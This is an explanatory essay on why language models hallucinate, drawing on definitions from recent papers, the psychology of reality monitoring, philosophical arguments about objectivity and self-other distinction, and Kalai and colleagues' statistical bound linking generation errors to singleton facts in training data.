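# Hallucination in language models and the distinctions between self and other, fact and fantasy

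## What hallucination is and which distinctions it involves

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Much of what it writes is accurate, but some is made up and stated in the same even tone, and researchers call this hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a freely available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, and all three were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

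At most one of those dates could have been right, so on at least two attempts the model gave a date it had no basis for, even though the prompt allowed it not to answer. Models also invent more elaborate details. When the same researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles with three different years, all wrong. DeepSeek's answer placed the degree at Harvard and Llama's at MIT.

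Language models may hallucinate because they fail to distinguish what they know from what they make up, or because they fail to distinguish what they produced from what somebody gave them. Much of the confusion about hallucination comes from treating these two different failures as the same.

### What counts as a hallucination

A workable definition of a hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in the model's sources. Researchers have argued over every part of this definition. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major venues between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucinations from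 answers that admit uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of the confusion over what "hallucination" means. The word first described machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage in a summary that the source document did not support, even a true one. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word also came to cover statements that are false about the world.

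An answer is faithful if it agrees with the text the model received, and factual if it agrees with the world. An older pair of terms describes how an answer departs from its source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that cannot be confirmed from the source. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. If a document says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the summary says it is in Rome, the error is intrinsic. If the summary of an article about Paris adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest, the error is extrinsic.

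That leaves open what "the source" is when the user supplies only a question. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the training data. If a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it may name Tokyo. The answer is out of date and so fails on factuality, but it agrees with the training data, so under this definition it is not a hallucination. If a model is instead given a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and is asked where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games did take place in Paris.

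The proposal is tidy, and it attributes hallucination to something developers can address. But it is hard to apply in practice because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) instead criticizes the split between factuality and faithfulness for confusing the source of an error (ignorance of the world or misreading of the input) with the standard for judging the answer.

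Liu and colleagues would settle such disputes by requiring evaluators to state their assumptions. An evaluator must specify a reference world that fixes what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for which source takes priority when two conflict. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is wrong when judged against the passage but correct when judged against the real world. No further fact seems to determine which verdict is the real one, so factuality and faithfulness are best treated as two tests that an answer can pass or fail separately. The choice also matters for measurement because, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out, comparing results across benchmarks partly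 means comparing the benchmarks' definitions.

Kim and colleagues also divide errors by whether the model could have done better. They test this by rephrasing the question or changing the settings, without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a mistake people make when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If every version produces a confident error, Kim and colleagues call it a confabulation. The label depends on the versions tried, since one more paraphrase might produce the right answer and change the label to illusion.

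Confabulation is originally a clinical term for the false stories that some patients with brain damage produce to fill gaps in memory. Unlike liars, who assert what they believe is false in order to mislead, these patients have no intent to deceive. Kalai and colleagues prefer to compare the model to a student bluffing in an exam, which is a less innocent comparison because the student knows the answer is a guess. Which comparison fits is an empirical question that depends on whether anything inside the model represents the guess as a guess.

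Requested fiction is a different case. The computer scientist Ted Selker, in BLOG@CACM's *Fantasy, the Restrained AI Cousin of Hallucination*, distinguishes confabulation, which fills gaps between known things with plausible stories, from fantasy, which concerns possibilities in an imaginary world. Users often want fantasy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls statements made while playing a character or a devil's advocate "performative assertions", a term Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Liu and colleagues use the example of Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. A model that names its capital "Freedstadt" in a comic sketch has done its job, but if it gives the same name in reply to a sincere question about geography, it has hallucinated, because it is then presenting the name as fact.

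### How a model produces text

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A separate procedure then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can sample, drawing at random according to the probabilities. Two common settings for sampling are temperature, which makes the distribution flatter or more peaked, and "top-p", which restricts the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. Sampling explains how one prompt could yield three different birthdays, but not why the model put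 so much probability on dates and so little on a refusal.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers produce a base model by adjusting the network until it predicts a very large body of text well, including encyclopedias, novels, jokes and mistakes. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) observes that models absorb all of this text without an explicit mechanism for telling truth from falsehood. There is also a mathematical argument that a base model would make errors even if its training text had none. In post-training, developers train the base model further to behave as an assistant and follow instructions. They hope it also learns to say when it doesn't know something.

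An assistant still only continues text. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, describes how software turns a conversation into text for the model to continue. The software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. A chat template then turns the list into a single sequence of tokens, usually with special tokens that mark where each message begins and whose it is. In many formats, the sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

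Formats vary widely. An earlier version of the guide, Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, shows that Llama 2's format puts markers around the user's messages but not the assistant's, while the format for BlenderBot, an older model, uses little more than blank spaces. The guide also states that language models "do not intrinsically have special handling for roles". Models learn how to use the markers during training.

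A language model's earlier output returns to it as input, in the same form as everyone else's text. Within an answer, each new token joins the sequence and conditions the next. Across a conversation, the assistant's last message stays in the transcript alongside the user's messages and any documents. The role marker is some evidence of who wrote what, but it isn't a guarantee, because developers can write the opening of the assistant's message themselves. This is called prefilling, and the model then continues from text it did not generate. If a person typed the same tokens that the model would have sampled, in the same positions, the network would carry out the same computation on them.

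### Fact against fantasy, self against other

The distinction between fact and fantasy is about whether a statement is true or merely possible to say. "Kalai's birthday is 15 June" is a grammatical English sentence of a kind that is often true, but that doesn't make it true. Bang and colleagues describe a case where a model fails to make this distinction. A user asks about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, which does not exist, and the model describes it as a well-known store with unique collections of novels.

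The distinction between self and other concerns whether the model produced a statement itself or got it from someone else. For example, a user might ask for help planning a colleague's party without mentioning a date. The model drafts an invitation and fills in 15 June as a placeholder. Ten messages later it writes that the caterer must come on 15 June, "the date you gave me". The placeholder was harmless in the draft, but it became a hallucination through source confusion, when the model credited its own guess to the user.

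Either distinction can fail while the other holds. A model that has invented Storyhouse might answer quite correctly, if the user asks, that the description was its own and that the user supplied only the name. It has kept track of origin and lost track of truth. The Olympics on Mars show the reverse. The model that answers "Paris" is right about the world, and its mistake is to credit the document with something that came from its own training. (It may also have judged the document absurd and silently corrected it, which would be a failure to follow the question rather than a confusion.)

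The distinction between self and other interacts with the distinction between fact and fantasy. Content from outside often deserves more trust than a model's own guess, so a model that mistakes its guess for something the user said has a bad reason to rely on it. But a claim's origin never establishes whether it is true, since users make mistakes, documents contain fiction, and a model can correctly work out something nobody told it.

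### Reality monitoring and the efference copy

Reality monitoring is the human ability to tell the real from the imagined. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye gave it that name and set out a theory of it in 1981. In *Reality Monitoring*, Johnson traces the question to earlier work with John Bransford, in which Johnson told people a story about a spy who throws a secret document into a fireplace just in time. Listeners later tended to wrongly recognise the sentence "the spy burned the secret document". This was not in the story, and the spy might have been hiding the paper in an unlit fireplace. Johnson wondered what stops people from sliding into wholesale fabrication if ordinary understanding adds so much.

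The theory's central claim is that memories carry no label of origin. People infer the origin from a memory's features (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017, *Monitoring what is real*). Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. These features can mislead. For example, people who imagine words in another speaker's voice are more likely to claim later that they heard that speaker say them. Slower reasoning can correct a quick impression by drawing on other evidence, such as a train ticket in a pocket that supports the memory of a journey.

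Garrison and colleagues used familiar word pairs to study reality monitoring, the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. Participants either received a whole pair, such as "Laurel and Hardy", or received "Laurel and" and supplied the rest. Later they saw the first word and had to judge whether they had perceived its partner, had imagined it, or had not encountered the pair in the experiment. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts the task for models.

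Reality monitoring, however, covers only part of the distinction between fact and fantasy. A reader of Conan Doyle who correctly remembers that the Baker Street address came from an outside source, a printed page, must still know that it belongs to a story. *Memory of Fictional Information* therefore treats memory for fiction as a separate subject, which earlier theories had mostly overlooked. The comparison with models also needs some care because human memories have no source labels, whereas chat transcripts usually label sources with role markers. Training text is more like human memory in this respect, since little besides wording and context shows which parts are fiction.

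Physiologists have a related idea about movement. When an animal turns its head, the scene sweeps across its eyes, yet the animal does not react as though the world had spun. In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the nervous system keeps a copy of its outgoing command to the muscles, called an efference copy, and uses it to subtract the sensations that the movement will cause. Whatever sensation remains must come from outside. *A History of Corollary Discharge* recounts their experiment on flies, which normally turn to follow a moving scene. The researchers rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, so that its own movement made the scene flow the wrong way. Once the fly began to move, it circled continuously, because the expected and actual signals no longer cancelled and it kept following the motion it was causing.

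Speech offers a closer parallel to text. In *A primer on corollary discharges* (the broader modern term for such signals), Whitford and Ford (2026) describe experiments in which people repeatedly say "ah". Their auditory cortex responds less to the sound as they make it than to a recording of it played afterwards. If the experimenters distort the sound before it reaches the speaker's ears, this reduction disappears, so the signal must carry a prediction of what the voice will sound like. According to *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, animals without such a mechanism would react to their own actions as if their environment had imposed them.

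When a language model generates text, each sampled token returns as input with no separate built-in signal marking it as the model's own. The role marker is the closest thing to such a signal. A model might also infer authorship from the text itself, for instance from the probability it assigns to the wording, much as people infer the origin of a memory from its features.

### Calibration and abstention

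A model that separates fact from fantasy well should reflect the many degrees of confidence between knowing a thing and making it up. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the standard example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every level c. The confidence may be explicit, as in "I am 80% sure", or implied by the probability that the model assigns to its answer.

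Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. A model can also hallucinate when its underlying probabilities are calibrated. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it could correctly assign each date a chance of about 1 in 365, then pick one at random and state it as fact. Calibration also bears only on the distinction between fact and fantasy. A model could assign the right probability to every claim and still attribute its own claims to the user.

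The birthday prompt invited the model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Kim and colleagues group abstentions with hedged answers such as "I am not sure but maybe", because both warn the reader. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that always abstained would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. Bang and colleagues add that abstention keeps invented content out of an answer but gives the model no new knowledge, so a model can hallucinate less while answering the same number of questions correctly.

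## The philosophical argument that hallucination is a failure of objectivity

Philosophers were asking how anyone tells fact from fantasy long before there were language models. Much of their work concerns objectivity, which here means treating a statement as answerable to a world that does not depend on the speaker's own thoughts or words. If models lack objectivity, that could explain why they state inventions and facts in the same tone. The materials for such an argument come from P. F. Strawson, Donald Davidson and Brian Cantwell Smith. None of the three set out the whole of it, but one version runs as follows:

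1. To make an objective claim, a thinker must separate how things are from how it represents them.
2. To do that, it must grasp itself as one source of representations among others.
3. A system trained only on text need not acquire either ability.
4. If a system lacks both abilities, nothing in it holds its output to the world, however fluent that output is.
5. So we should expect a system trained only on text to hallucinate.

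The first two premises concern what it takes to have certain concepts, so philosophers have to settle them by argument. The premise about training is empirical, and it is too weak, because a model may acquire an ability that its training does not require. Explaining the hallucinations of actual models requires the stronger claim that those models have not acquired the two abilities.

### Error and surprise

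Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, defends something close to the first premise with an example about surprise. A person believes there is a coin in their pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, the person must form a new belief and also notice that the old one was false. Noticing this is a belief about a belief, and it involves the idea that the pocket's contents never depended on what anyone thought. Davidson concludes that a creature without the concept of belief, and so without the concept of objective truth, has no beliefs.

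He does not think a system has beliefs just because it behaves as if it does. Someone who knew no engineering might explain a heat-seeking missile by supposing that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. The explanation would predict the missile's path but still be wrong, because the desire belonged to the people who built it. A critic of language models can similarly argue that the beliefs a model seems to express belong to the people who wrote its training text.

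Strawson came to a similar view through Kant. In *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), he argued that the thought "this is how I experience things" presupposes a contrast with "this is how things are". *Unity, Objectivity, and the Passivity of Experience* (Gomes, 2016) reconstructs the argument and separates the idea that something can seem to be so and not be so (fallibility) from the idea that something can be so without anyone perceiving it (partiality). Children apparently grasp partiality first. By about three they understand that an obstacle can block someone's view of an object, but they usually don't understand until after four that a white object looks red through a red filter.

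A language model with some grasp of partiality would treat Adam Kalai's birthday as a fact that exists but that it lacks, and would abstain. If it had some grasp of fallibility, it would treat the date it had just produced as possibly wrong. DeepSeek-V3 showed neither when it gave three wrong birthdays, but three answers to one prompt are weak evidence about a system's general abilities.

The philosopher Tyler Burge, whom Gomes cites, rejects the first premise. He denies that thinking about ordinary objects requires understanding that they exist independently of one's experience. A bee can be right or wrong about where a flower is without any idea of being right or wrong. If Burge is correct, the premise sets too high a standard for a thinker that merely represents the world. It remains plausible for more demanding activities, such as withdrawing a claim or marking it as a guess, which are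 the activities that matter for hallucination.

### The self as one source among others

The second premise is harder to defend. In *Individuals* (1959), Strawson argued that people can ascribe states of consciousness to themselves only if they can ascribe them to others. Latta, in *Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis*, takes this passage as the start of a case against Descartes's picture of the mind. But a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare cites a footnote in which Strawson calls the point purely logical. On that reading, it says only that anyone who can apply a predicate to one thing, whether "red" or "in pain", must be prepared to apply it to other things, not that having a self requires the company of others.

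Davidson's version does require a second creature. A person bolted to the ground could tell the direction of an object but not its distance, because measuring distance takes sightings from two places. Davidson thinks the concept of objective truth likewise requires two creatures who respond to the same object and to each other, with language as the baseline between them. He calls this triangulation. He admits that he does not know how to show that it is the only route to the concept, and he offers the surveying analogy instead.

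Strawson's argument also has a gap. Kant described a kind of awareness that brings its own object into existence, which he thought only God could have. Gomes points out that a being who thought of all its experiences in this way could ascribe them to itself without contrasting appearance with reality, and that Strawson gives no argument against this possibility. To fill the gap, Gomes suggests that people who ascribe experiences to themselves must be able to think of those experiences as passive, meaning that the object determines the experience and not the other way round.

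Although this idea comes from theology, it applies quite directly to language models. When a model describes the nonexistent bookstore Storyhouse, the shop exists only in the description. That would be fine in a novel, where the author decides what the shop is like, but in a factual answer something other than the words has to determine that. A model that treated everything in its transcript as passively received, including its own sentences, would mistake what it had made for something it had found. *Scrutinizing the foundations* (Esanu, 2024) raises the possibility that language models are solipsistic because they induce delusions in themselves in roughly this way.

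### Piaget and the idea that the two distinctions are one

The argument holds that distinguishing fact from fantasy depends on distinguishing self from other. In *The Child's Conception of the World* (1926), the psychologist Jean Piaget reported asking children where dreams come from and where the names of things are. Younger children tended to answer that dreams come from outside and take place in the room, and that the sun's name is in the sun. Piaget called this outlook realism and thought it came from ignorance of the self, because a child who does not know that it has a point of view mistakes that point of view for the world itself.

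On this account, learning to tell self from other and learning to tell fact from fantasy are the same discovery. When the child recognises the dream as its own, it also learns that the dream was never in the room. Classing something as fantasy means assigning it to oneself instead of to the outside world, where one places facts.

Later work suggests that young children confuse thoughts with real things less than Piaget believed. In 1986 Henry Wellman and David Estes told three-year-olds about one boy who had a cookie and another who was only thinking about a cookie, and most of the children knew which cookie could be touched.

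The comparison with models is weaker still. A child has a body and meets objects that resist it before it can talk about them, whereas a language model starts with language. A model can explain Piaget's theory and correctly state that dreams happen in people's heads, but this shows only that it has learned what people write about dreams. The Storyhouse example also showed that one distinction can fail while the other holds, so at most the two have a common origin. If they do, training a model to keep track of who said what should also make it invent less, even if the training doesn't address truth, and this can be tested.

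### What text leaves out, and what it carries

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith gives the best-known argument that current methods will not produce objectivity. He distinguishes reckoning, the calculation that computers can do, from judgment. The University of Toronto, where he taught, describes judgment as deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Schrier (2021), reviewing the book in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, writes that Smith's complaint is that nobody is trying to build a system that understands that objects are real and takes part in a shared world. Schrier stresses that Smith does not object to a mind being artificial.

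Two of Smith's ideas make the complaint more concrete. According to Drossbucket's blog essay *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), he locates representation in a "middle distance" between direct causal contact and total irrelevance. A compass needle responds directly to the magnetic field and does not need to represent it, but a traveller planning tomorrow's journey must represent a train that is not there yet. Smith also contrasts a map of the islands in Ontario's Georgian Bay with an aerial photograph, an example retold in the London Review of Books' *Insanely complicated hopelessly inadequate*. The map shows separate islands with clear edges. The photograph also shows the land under the water, and it is hard to tell where one island ends or how many there are. Text resembles the map because its writers have already divided the world into things, so a model that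 learns from text inherits those divisions and does not have to make them itself.

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) apply a related idea from Heidegger to the architecture of models. They give the prompt "Aristotle learned important lessons from Galileo about celestial motion" and ask for an explanation of the influence. A model may smoothly explain something that could not have happened, even though it often gives the right dates when asked directly when each man lived. The example is good evidence that a model can have a fact without being constrained by it. They also make the wider claim that the architecture makes hallucination inevitable, because a model must always continue and has no option to abstain. This does not follow, because a model can continue with "I don't know."

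A strong reply is that text is connected to the world, because people wrote most of it in response to the world. Thousands of writers mention that Lyon is south of Paris, or complain about the two-hour train between them, and a model will predict all these sentences better if it represents where the cities are. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) quotes, and opposes, a passage in which the philosopher David Chalmers argues along similar lines. Chalmers suggests that the best possible prediction of the next word may require generally true beliefs, and adds that post-training often rewards true answers directly. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière similarly argue that training can select internal states because they help a model represent the world accurately.

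*Language Without Propositions* answers that the likeliest words and the true words can differ. The myth that people use 10% of their brains appears in print more often than its correction. This is a fair point about raw frequency, but a model predicts words in context, and the likely next words in a neuroscience textbook differ from those on a motivational poster. To predict both well, a model must represent something about who is speaking and how reliable such speakers are. Training on text therefore pushes a model to distinguish sources, but it does not obviously push the model to count itself as one, since a base model's training text is almost entirely other people's. The third premise is therefore better defended in its claim about the self than in its other half.

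Tracking the world in this way may not be enough for a model's output to mean anything about it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that it is not. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols get their meaning from things and not just from other symbols, and the paper argues that models circumvent this problem without solving it. In its formal account, a person reaches claims about the world by consulting and interpreting content that is already grounded. Using a model adds a prompt and an output to this process, which still relies on the same human content.

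Davidson meant triangulation partly to address a version of this difficulty. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* illustrates it with television. What a viewer sees has causes in the set, the cable box, the station and the distant event, and something has to make the viewer's thought about the event rather than the box. A model's sentence about Lyon also has a chain of causes, which runs back through text and authors to the city. Davidson held that a computer without the right causal history would not be thinking at all. Kuczynski argues in *Davidson on Turing* that this reasoning is fallacious because only some concepts depend on a causal tie to their object. The dispute matters less for hallucination than it may seem, since a model could get birthdays right without meaning anything by them, and people can make up a birthday even when they mean what they say.

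### Rival diagnoses

Other philosophers think the problem is indifference to truth. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), use Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who cares about the truth enough to hide it, and a bullshitter, who does not care whether a statement is true. They call speech "soft" bullshit if it shows this indifference and "hard" bullshit if it is also meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They are confident that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit.

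One problem with calling hallucination bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth, is that the description applies equally to a model's true statements. If the same indifference produces "Paris is the capital of France" and a false birthday, it cannot explain why the model is so much more reliable about capitals than birthdays. *Language Without Propositions* also argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter understands the norm of truth and could follow it, whereas a model has no concept of truth to disregard. If the diagnosis is revised to say that models lack this concept, it becomes similar to the objectivity argument.

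Confabulation, the second diagnosis, fits the lack of intent better. In Anton's syndrome, people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex may deny that they are blind and describe a room they cannot see, unaware that they have no visual evidence for the description. Hicks and colleagues also object to this comparison, because it implies that the system normally tries to tell the truth and occasionally fails. But the comparison is useful because it suggests checking whether a model lacks a signal of missing knowledge or has one that fails to reach the output.

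Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. In one of their examples, a model playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object but has not necessarily settled on one. If the user asks for the answer, then returns to the same point in the conversation and asks again, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. The paper uses the same method to distinguish kinds of false statement. If the model is making something up, repeated answers should vary widely. If it learned a falsehood, or its training ended before the facts changed, it should give the same wrong answer each time, as a sincere but misinformed person would.

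By that test, Kalai's three birthdays were made up. The role-play account describes how a model can speak without anyone in particular asserting anything, but it does not explain why the character acts as if it knows everything, when a helpful and honest character would have said that it did not know.

*Language Without Propositions* offers the most recent diagnosis. A proposition is what a whole sentence states, and it can be true or false. The paper argues that models represent tokens but have no adequate representation of propositions, so truth cannot constrain what they generate. It calls this the truth representation problem and distinguishes it from the truth source problem, which is that nothing reliably marks the true statements in a model's training data or prompts. Solving either problem would leave the other unsolved.

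The paper's best evidence comes from attempts to edit what models know. In one experiment it cites, correcting a model's false belief about the capital of Namibia made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. This should not happen if each fact were stored separately. The paper therefore recommends giving each atomic proposition, meaning one whose truth is independent of the others, its own vector. This would be difficult, because a space with *d* dimensions holds only *d* linearly independent vectors, and models have thousands of dimensions while an encyclopedia has millions of facts.

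More seriously, the preprint of *Language Without Propositions* concedes that models do represent atomic propositions, spread over very many vectors. Its argument then concerns how models represent propositions rather than whether they do. A city map stored in scattered pieces on a computer's disk can still guide a driver. The paper also says that models produce so many falsehoods that Davidson's principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must assume a speaker is mostly right, cannot apply to them. But how often models are wrong has to be measured, and it depends heavily on what people ask them.

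### The word "hallucination"

Many of the same writers object to the word "hallucination". von Csefalvay, in *Just noise in the neurons*, complains that it implies senses or inner experience that have gone wrong, when models have no eyes or ears. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) adds that human hallucinations are often symptoms of a disorder, whereas a model's errors come from its ordinary statistical workings. *Language Without Propositions* raises the concern that the word makes a basic flaw sound like a rare glitch. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) uses the word to ask whether a system that hallucinates could have a mind, a question the critics would prefer the word not to raise.

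These objections are mostly right, but some psychologists explain hallucinated voices as inner speech that a person mistakes for someone else's. In that respect, "hallucination" describes source confusion quite well, and better than it describes an error such as a wrong birthday. Liu and colleagues expect people to keep using the word regardless, and would rather make it precise than replace it.

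### What would refute the argument

Experiments could refute the third premise in the strong form that the argument needs. They would do so if they showed that a model trained on text alone represents whether a statement is true separately from how often people write it, represents its own earlier statements differently from other people's, and makes different claims when either representation is altered. Researchers have already done a good deal of work on internal representations of truth, so this is a practical possibility. A different result would weaken the fourth premise. If a model clearly could make both distinctions, used that ability, and hallucinated as much as before, then lacking the ability could not be what causes hallucination.

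A failure to find such representations would need careful interpretation. Gomes notes that everything is either made in India or not, but people experience most things as neither. Likewise, every statement a model makes is either supported or invented, but the model may not represent it as either. Mislabeling inventions as facts is a different fault from applying no label, and would probably need a different remedy.

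Hallucination is a kind of behaviour, so a lack that makes no difference to behaviour cannot explain it. A defender of the argument might respond to any evidence that a model distinguishes self from other and fact from fantasy by saying that it only behaves as if it did, much as Davidson's missile only behaves as if it had desires. That may be right as philosophy of mind, but it would not explain why models hallucinate.

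The deflationary reply is that hallucination can be explained without appealing to objectivity. Kalai and colleagues regard hallucinations as ordinary errors under uncertainty. They compare the model to a student bluffing on an exam, and support the comparison with a statistical account of training. The student understands objectivity but guesses anyway because a blank answer gets no points, so having the concept of truth is not enough to stop a speaker from making things up. The statistical account also predicts which facts models will get wrong, such as arbitrary ones that appear rarely in the training data, while the objectivity argument makes no such prediction.

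*Epistemic Traps* (2026) lies somewhere between the two positions. It models an agent that chooses rationally but treats fluency and factual accuracy as a single scale of "quality". Such an agent can rationally choose to state falsehoods confidently. The paper shows that this problem has the same mathematical form as sycophancy, in which an agent merges honesty with agreeing with the user. This supports the idea that a missing distinction is enough to produce hallucination, but it does not establish that real models lack that distinction.

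Uncertainty about the world also explains the birthdays well, but it is a weaker explanation for the party date that the model credited to the user. The transcript shows plainly who supplied that date, so knowing more about parties would not prevent the mistake.

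## Statistical theory: why training produces confident guesses

Kalai and colleagues support their comparison of language models to bluffing students with a two-part argument. The first part, a theorem about pretraining, is that a base model that fits its training text well will state some falsehoods, even if the text contains none. The second part is that developers then grade models in a way that rewards guessing. The argument first appeared in September 2025, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

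### Writing and judging

A base model could in principle avoid all errors by answering everything with "I don't know" or by reciting accurate training documents word for word. Kalai and colleagues therefore need to show that a model that learns to predict text in general cannot avoid errors in either of these ways. They do this by comparing writing with a simpler task, judging whether a given text is valid.

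Let X be the set of all plausible texts, leaving gibberish aside. Every text in X belongs either to V, the valid texts, or to E, the errors. For hallucination, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood in it. The training text follows a probability distribution p that gives no weight to E, which is a generous assumption, since real training text has plenty of mistakes. The base model is another distribution, p̂, and its error rate is the probability that it generates something in E:

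err = p̂(E)

In the "Is-It-Valid" task, a judge sees one text at a time and labels it valid or not. Half of the texts come from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can act as the judge without further training. It computes the probability p̂(x) of the text and labels the text valid if that probability is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of texts that it labels wrongly, then

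err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The term δ measures a mild form of miscalibration. It is the gap between two totals for the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|: their total probability under the model and their total probability under the training distribution. When both terms are small, the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when judging whether texts are valid.

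The proof covers the judge's two kinds of mistake. First, the judge accepts an error when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Errors make up half of the test and are equally likely, so each appears with probability 1/(2|E|), and the model generates an accepted error more than twice as often. Second, the judge rejects a valid text when the model gives it a probability of 1/|E| or less. Suppose that such texts account for a fifth of the training distribution, and therefore a tenth of the test. Apart from the discrepancy δ, the model must also assign a fifth of its probability to texts at or below the threshold. Little of this can go to valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

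For example, suppose a body of text mentions the birthday of each of 1,000 people equally often. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, 364 for each person, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. The training data are a finite sample and cover only 800 of the people. A sensible model memorises those 800 birthdays, and for each of the other 200 people it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Every statement about the 200 then has a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the judge rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 true statements make up a tenth of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The model and the training distribution both give 80% of their probability to the 800 memorised statements, so δ is zero. The bound puts the error rate at 19.7% or more. The actual rate is 19.9%, because a fifth of the time the model writes about one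 of the 200 people missing from its training data, and it then gets the date wrong in 364 cases out of 365.

The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know" instead of a date for the 200. But δ would then rise to 0.2 and the bound would fall to zero, so under the theorem, a model can be honest in this way only if it is badly calibrated.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Cross-entropy grows when the model gives low probability to text that people write. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling so that all probabilities add up to 1. They show that if δ is not zero, some such factor would lower the cross-entropy. A network flexible enough to make this simple adjustment will tend to make it during training.

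### Facts that appear once

The 20% in the example came from knowing how many people the training data had missed. Nobody can list what a real corpus lacks, but statisticians can estimate how much is missing with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. If an ecologist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20%. The reasoning is that any of the 100 butterflies could equally well have been caught last, and in 20 of those cases the last butterfly would have belonged to a species not found among the other 99.

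Kalai and colleagues apply this to "arbitrary facts", which follow no pattern, so that learning one person's birthday is no help with anyone else's. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the share of training examples that answer a question no other example answers. With a probability of at least 99%, a model trained on N examples satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, or 364 for birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. How close it comes to 20% depends on N. With a billion examples, the two correction terms take off roughly half a percentage point each. With a million, the last correction alone is nearly 12 points.

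The theorem holds even if a model perfectly memorises every birthday in its training data, so it does not claim that models forget what they have seen only once. Singletons matter because they indicate how many more birthdays are missing from the training data, and those are the ones the model gets wrong.

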